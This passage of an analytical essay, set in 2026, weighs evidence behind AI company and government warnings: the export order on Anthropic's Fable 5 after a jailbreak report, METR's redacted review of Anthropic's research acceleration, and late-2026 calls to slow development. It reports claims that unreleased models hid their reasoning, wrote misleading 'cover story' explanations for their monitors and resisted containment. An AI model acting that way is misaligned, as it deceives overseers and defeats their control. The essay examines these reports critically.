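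Foreign officials and politicians objected mainly to losing access. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said precautions should not discriminate against partners. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. In France, the politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. Even some supporters of export controls on advanced AI were puzzled. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order "was not well thought-out" because it barred Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from their own research.

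On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was giving its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown reported that OpenAI called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out "a repeatable process for future model releases". The wider release followed in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that companies need a predictable process that makes clear which standards they must meet. Anthropic also wanted such a process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and transparent rules.

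### Whether Anthropic's warnings led to the order

Anthropic had spent two months telling the public and officials that models like Mythos were unusually dangerous. Willison (2026) thought such warnings had helped cause the shutdown. In his view, non-technical officials had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

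This could happen partly because the case for a precaution depends on how much harm it does compared with the danger. In the earlier example, a precaution that did a fifth as much harm as the danger had a threshold of 20%. If a developer's warnings convince officials that the danger is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to 2%. A weak report about a jailbreak that would not have justified a shutdown before the warnings might then justify one.

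Anthropic's reassurances were also less believable than its warnings. It gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from general release in April, but it was trying to get a product back on the market when it called the jailbreak minor in June. An official who knew nothing else about the case could reasonably have given the June statement less weight. As The Decoder noted, Amodei had also said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death", which made it harder for the company to play one down.

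Still, the warnings do not explain why the order came when it did. Officials had known about Mythos since the spring and let Anthropic release Fable 5, and they acted only after they heard about Amazon's findings. They also had an older dispute with the company. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

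The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason for the order. But officials asked OpenAI to limit its models before release, while they ordered Anthropic to restrict models that customers were already using. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's warnings made officials take Amazon's report more seriously, and that the bad relationship made a quiet settlement harder. It is impossible to tell how much each contributed without the officials' records.

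British tests and many software repairs had supported Anthropic's main claims about Mythos, so the company didn't need to keep quiet about the model. But it could have proposed its severity scale before releasing Fable 5, which would have given officials a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones before they heard of any.

### Whether the order weakens later government warnings

A warning achieves little unless people believe it, but a company will usually obey an order backed by criminal penalties whether or not it believes the reasons. Anthropic obeyed the US order while calling it a mistake. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 is therefore poor evidence that it trusted the government's judgement. Better evidence would come from a case where officials need voluntary help, for example if they asked foreign banks to disconnect a system because of a secret finding.

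The foreign reactions do not show that allies had stopped believing American warnings about AI. Regnier accepted that the danger was serious, and Tugendhat saw the order as a result of AI's growing military importance. Allies had learned that Washington might cut them off without notice, which damaged its reputation as a supplier more than its credibility about danger. American security specialists doubted the danger more directly, and their distrust could matter more because they are among the people whose help the government would need in a real emergency.

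Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so nobody could prove him wrong. This made the letter even harder to check than the American case against Iraq in 2003, which included specific claims that inspectors could investigate. Outsiders could only guess at his motives, and the dispute with the Pentagon was an obvious possibility. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* argues that secrecy prevented scrutiny that might have stopped a bad decision, and claims that the officials responsible had not read the report.

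At first, the government had a good reason for secrecy, since describing the jailbreak might have helped attackers. That reason largely disappeared within days, when Moussouris publicly explained the technique. CAISI could then have published a short statement of how many flaws Fable 5 had found, whether weaker models could find them, and what else worried the government. If officials had secret intelligence that someone planned to use the jailbreak, they could have said so without revealing the source.

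Instead, Lutnick announced on 30 June that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The next day, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls.

Lifting the controls does not settle whether they were necessary. Supporters can argue that the new classifier removed a real danger, and critics that eight other models had the same abilities throughout. The public evidence on the jailbreak favours the critics, though the government may have known something not in Amazon's report.

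## Outside reviewers who see what the public cannot: METR at Anthropic

During the dispute over Fable 5, hardly anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had read the report that started it. A developer can reduce this problem by showing its private evidence to an outside reviewer, who tells the public whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has done this for Anthropic since 2025. The public still has to trust METR, but METR doesn't sell Claude and has openly disagreed with Anthropic.

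### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without the redactions, so it knew what would be hidden from the public. It also obtained further private evidence, and Anthropic revised the report several times during the review. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted copy of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the newer Opus 4.6.

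Readers who trust a reviewer with this access can worry much less about redactions, because the reviewer can say whether anything important was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wrote that none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

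METR's review of 8 May 2026 was more critical. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if the other 15 people had all said no, a sample that small would be compatible with up to about 18% of all staff saying yes.

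METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked an important possibility, that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do the research alone.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. The lack of reports is decent evidence because many outsiders were using the model, though it could not show what was happening inside Anthropic. A reader who looked only at METR's conclusion would have missed that Anthropic's argument for it was poor.

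According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. It did not ask METR to comment on any particular redactions. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A report without redactions can therefore be as hard for the public to check as a heavily redacted one.

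METR published two versions of its review. In the first, it assessed Anthropic's report as received, and in the second, it took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the first version so that readers could see what Anthropic had got wrong before a reviewer pointed it out.

### Eleven weeks of private data

METR's next large project concerned the possibility that Anthropic had overlooked. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more, progress could become so fast that dangerous capabilities appear with little warning. Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether this had begun. METR published its assessment on 5 November. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes much of it, including METR's summary of what it could use:

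- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- records of how efficiently the models learned and how much computing power each kind of training used;
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with which advances;
- the amount of code that staff produced and the company's spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for information. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore study Anthropic's test scores but not rerun the tests.

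The unreleased models mattered because outsiders didn't know how good they were. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. From that day, a model can help build its successor, even if the public never hears of it.

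### Progress at about twice the old rate

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test results into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

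The newer, unreleased models also made it look more likely that Anthropic's pace of progress had lastingly increased. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the old pace, because a jump and a faster rate look the same at first. Suppose scores normally rise by one point a month and a new model arrives six points above the trend. If it was a jump, later models should stay about six points above the old trend, but if the rate has increased, the gap should keep growing.

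The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A composite score has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 is as big as one from 140 to 150 only under some assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

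At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The published test scores alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled. METR's judgement also rested on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

METR named other reasons why it might have overestimated the change. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.5 times. METR might also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had recently risen again.

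METR's researchers had not expected to find a large acceleration, since each further improvement in AI tends to need more effort than the last. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's finding deserves a little more trust because it contradicts what its own researchers expected.

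### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

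Another researcher said that AI let people try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. METR heard that Claude mostly worked as an assistant in this way. It was not yet making major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff described "signs of life".

Other figures from inside Anthropic sound more dramatic, but they measure different things.

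| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff thought they did their own work in October | Emoji votes on Slack, the company's chat system |
| 8 times | Code added per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | Anthropic's records |
| 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude "led" in August | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
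| 1.9 times | Growth of test scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores |

METR considered the Slack votes very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could easily mean that the company progresses only twice as fast. Suppose 55% of the time needed to produce a better model goes on work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other 45% goes on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The whole process would take about half as long. Even if AI did its part instantly, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast.

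In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used the amount of code produced to calculate that AI programming agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. That is a large assumption, because a programmer with an AI agent can easily produce a lot of unnecessary code. Kwa wrote that others at METR disagreed with him, and that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

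The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A model might rate the work of a closely related model too generously, and outsiders cannot read the work to check. Even if the index is accurate, it could be a poor measure of speed, because Claude may lead many minor tasks while people lead the few that matter most, which would fit what METR heard from staff.

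Some readers used the index to make forecasts anyway. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line gives 51% for February 2027. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds keep growing by the same factor, gives 92%, and the February and August figures alone cannot show which curve is right.

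### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. According to METR's account, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

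This was very different from METR's statement in May that the four companies had removed nothing important apart from the gaps it had marked. In November METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table or the surrounding text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But METR could not always say clearly what was missing without revealing sensitive information. Anthropic also removed the detailed list of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary.

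Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 and dispute how METR calculated it, but the redactions left them much less evidence for judging METR's finding that no serious shortage of ideas, data or computing power was likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of these possible bottlenecks. METR admitted that its opinion of them had changed several times as it received more details, so it was not confident in its final answer. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

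Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post on X, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was causing the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

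His argument about risk is serious. If METR had found, for example, that one new training method explained most of the progress, a full report would have shown every competitor which method to copy. But the same secret is both dangerous to publish and valuable to keep, so outsiders can't tell which consideration led Anthropic to remove a particular passage. Brinsa notes that METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

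METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because the conclusion may depend on which reviewer the company invites. Another competent reviewer might have read the same 100 pages and concluded that progress had sped up by 1.3 times, or by 3. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

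Anthropic could reduce that reliance without publishing the evidence by letting a second group read the full report and say whether it agreed. thezvi supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the report. Congress would not need Anthropic's permission, and it could hire experts to review the report.

What remained did not persuade sceptics. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic of runaway AI progress who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about runaway progress, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. thezvi instead thought METR was hinting that its private evidence made an even stronger case. That may be so, but METR's remarks about ambiguous evidence are some reason to doubt it.

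### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Along with the assessment, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had also given METR a private version.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic then wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". ETV Bharat quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level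 of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic can say that the public sentence matched its best guess, and the number was hardly wrong, but the sentence left out how unsure the company was. The 2002 American white paper on Iraqi weapons left out qualifications in much the same way, though there the omission exaggerated a danger.

METR's November finding does not by itself contradict the August sentence, because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with its rate in earlier years. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. Suppose the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's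 criticism of the August report is convincing mainly because METR had read the private version.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi quotes Cotra as writing that, from her reading of the policy and METR's report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Because Anthropic is measuring itself against its own threshold, it has a reason to prefer the lower of two reasonable figures.

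In this episode Anthropic told the public less than its private evidence suggested, which counts against the view that it always exaggerates what its models can do. When the August report came out, thezvi welcomed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the condition that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could tell whether Anthropic had met that condition. METR had read both, and found that the public version gave too mild a picture in this section.

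### Access by permission

Critics ask whether METR can be a real check on a company that decides what METR may see. METR accepts no payment for this work and relies on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates* page. AI companies give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text in which they charge for use, according to its *Featured Research* page. METR could probably afford to buy tokens, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or private records. Losing a company's cooperation would therefore hurt METR much more than losing the free tokens.

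Some reviewers also have personal connections to AI companies. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the November assessment's co-authors during the project, and that the person declined. METR disclosed the offer and has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. It also said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time. In May it had acknowledged that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Cotra, for example, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents in August, is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board.

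None of this shows that METR changed a finding, but even a mild reluctance to criticize would make its approval much weaker evidence. Suppose 60% of a developer's claims are sound, and a reviewer endorses 95% of the sound ones. If the reviewer rejects four out of five unsound claims, its endorsement should raise a listener's confidence in a claim from 60% to 88%. If friendship or fear of losing access leads it to reject only one in five, the same endorsement should raise confidence only to 64%.

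The best evidence of METR's independence is that it found against Anthropic in May and again in November. Both findings embarrassed the company, which kept working with METR.

A subtler problem is that METR and Anthropic share an outlook. Many people at both organizations believe that AI could soon become extremely dangerous, and a reviewer with that belief may be more likely to see acceleration in ambiguous data. The disclosure rules about money and jobs don't cover shared beliefs. METR's low expectations beforehand are some evidence against this bias, but sceptics would find the result more persuasive if one of them had been on the team.

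In October Anthropic gave METR a more permanent position. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover.

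These terms are better than those for the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that was not public. How much better they are depends on what counts as "narrowly defined". Anthropic keeps tighter control over other reviewers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

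Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Until laws require such audits, a company with something to hide can decline them, and the public will learn most about the companies that volunteer.

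### OpenAI's smaller estimate

In mid-November OpenAI published its own research on the same question. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the research contained richer data than METR's assessment and reached a much more modest conclusion. On a measure similar to the index METR used, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. Its researchers still found AI help very valuable, and many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

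Both estimates could be right, because a company's acceleration depends on how fast it was progressing before. Suppose two companies now gain 16 points a year on the same index. If one used to gain 8 and the other 14, the first has doubled its rate while the second has raised its rate by only 14%. METR's concern that Anthropic had been unusually slow before late 2025 gives some support to this explanation.

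OpenAI's heavy use of AI is also compatible with a steady rate of improvement. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. In that case, AI would already be doing a lot of the work at OpenAI, but a comparison with past years would show no acceleration.

OpenAI gave outsiders more data to challenge than METR did, but its own researchers chose and analysed that data. METR did not work for Anthropic, but readers can't follow most of its reasoning. A fairer comparison would need both companies to give one reviewer the scores for all their models, including unreleased ones, over the same dates. Anthropic's figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 only because METR included the newest unreleased models, so leaving out a few models at either company could noticeably change the result.

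## The calls of late 2026 to slow AI development

From September to November 2026, leaders and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the AI industry to slow down. They based much of their case on unreleased models that outsiders could not examine. METR's redacted assessment supported their claim that progress had sped up, at least at Anthropic, but it could not show whether people were losing control of the newest models.

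### September: a resignation and two essays

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted.

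Jacob Coxon got far more attention when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

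Coxon published no documents or test results. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a specific warning. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who called the post "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, confirmed that he and others held the belief Coxon described. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His statement is good evidence of what the researchers think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

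Other critics looked into Coxon himself. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reported that he had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, that the *Wall Street Journal* had published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted, and that he had once held a scholarship funded by an early Anthropic investor. These details suggest he planned the announcement carefully, but they have no bearing on whether his warning was correct.

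Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave more specific reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

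Readers could check Amodei's account of the break-in against the published investigations, but not how fast his company's unreleased models were improving, on which his 6-to-12-month forecast depended. The forecast gave a date only for what a swarm would be able to do, so it would not prove him wrong if the internet was undisturbed in September 2027.

Amodei's critics mostly didn't ask for more evidence. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks replied, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down if their models scared them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the head of the leading AI company decide how fast everyone should develop the technology.

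### November: internal figures and anonymous sources

In his next essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. A model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, so a lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores translate as follows.

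| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a score they would not exceed until they could monitor their models better. He acknowledged that publishing the figures helped OpenAI's competitors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat such data as trade secrets, and that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The public therefore can't rerun the test, but OpenAI gave access to Microsoft, which reported a score of 0.819 for its own model.

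The figures are better evidence of progress than of danger. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score although OpenAI built them almost three years apart, so the measure misses everything a model gains after pretraining. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki didn't know what would appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either, so his warning about that range is precautionary, though it does include a number.

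OpenAI also explained its recent acceleration more modestly than Amodei had explained Anthropic's. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, the company attributed it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

After OpenAI published its numbers, Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, asked Anthropic for its own, arguing that they couldn't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to release them. His argument resembles the one about sellers who hide their quality scores, and it has the same weakness, because disclosure might have harmed Anthropic for another reason. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a legal "quiet period" until 14 December, during which any new figure might have led investors to ask why it wasn't in the prospectus. Anthropic will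 have less reason to withhold its numbers after that date.

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Axios published a more alarming report with less public evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of these models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them, and had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some employees wanted to stop training new models.

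A reporter who knows her sources' names and jobs can judge them better than her readers can, and a report with two dozen sources is less likely to rest on one person's grudge or mistake. But the two companies have thousands of employees, and frightened ones are probably more willing to talk to a journalist, so the report can't show how common the fear is. It also included no test results, such as how often a model had hidden its reasoning. Mills offered mathematical proofs by unreleased models as public evidence of the models' power, but a proof doesn't show whether people can control the model that wrote it.

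Neither company denied the report in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That would be a sensible next step, since Congress could question the employees under oath and hear the dangerous details in private.

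In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the delay was not a response to any incident, and Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work was not ready.

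The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed perplexity as one basis for the limits but gave no number.

People who already feared advanced AI wanted more justification from Amodei too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked for a much better safety case, an evidence-based argument that Anthropic can build such systems safely. Amodei wrote that he believed Anthropic could do this and that he would stop if he changed his mind, but thezvi found no explanation of why he believed it or how he would find out if he was wrong. Amodei's essays contain both warnings and assurances of safety, and the assurances need at least as much evidence as the warnings.

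### Four theories about motive

Critics who thought the warnings insincere disagreed about what the companies wanted from them.

One theory is that warnings of danger advertise the product, since businesses may want to buy a system powerful enough to threaten humanity. In May 2025, Sacks accused Amodei of choosing "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The theory explains warnings that a model is brilliant at hacking better than warnings that a model deceives the people in charge of it, because few companies want to buy a model that disobeys them, however capable it is.

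Others think the companies want to distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction had again drawn attention away from present dangers such as the use of AI in war. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the AP article republished by ABC News, lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. But a hacking incident was central to Amodei's September essay. Shoker's complaint is more convincing about military uses and surveillance, which the essay's list of risks left out.

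Sacks's main accusation is regulatory capture. On 30 November, he said that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of a new law but the makers of many small custom models could not, according to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. A hypothetical law that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he also objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 calculations for training a model, which he said was about 100 times below the leading models.

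Whether a rule burdens small companies depends on where legislators set the threshold. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches. A start-up far behind the frontier would not be covered until it began to catch up, which is also when it would begin to threaten Anthropic commercially.

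Anthropic's private lobbying gives the capture theory some support. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for stronger federal powers and for states to be free to go further. He also wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which answered Townhall's complaint that his September essay had ignored liability. He may have changed his mind or responded to criticism. The text of any bill Anthropic supports next year will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

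The fourth theory concerns the sale of shares. Both companies had announced preliminary filings in early June. According to Daily Sabah, Gary Marcus told reporters that month that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" to calm a public backlash. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches lists several warnings that came close to product launches or financial events, but admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. In 2026 Anthropic released models so often that almost any essay would have been published close to a launch.

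Share prices also don't show whether the warnings were meant to sell shares. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the pretraining delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway. On the morning of the Axios report, the shares had fallen below the offer price for the first time. If the warnings were only meant to sell shares, Amodei could have stopped making them after 19 November, though executives who still own shares also care about the price after that date.

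### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that all these theories were clearly false. He argued that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He added that the warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot.

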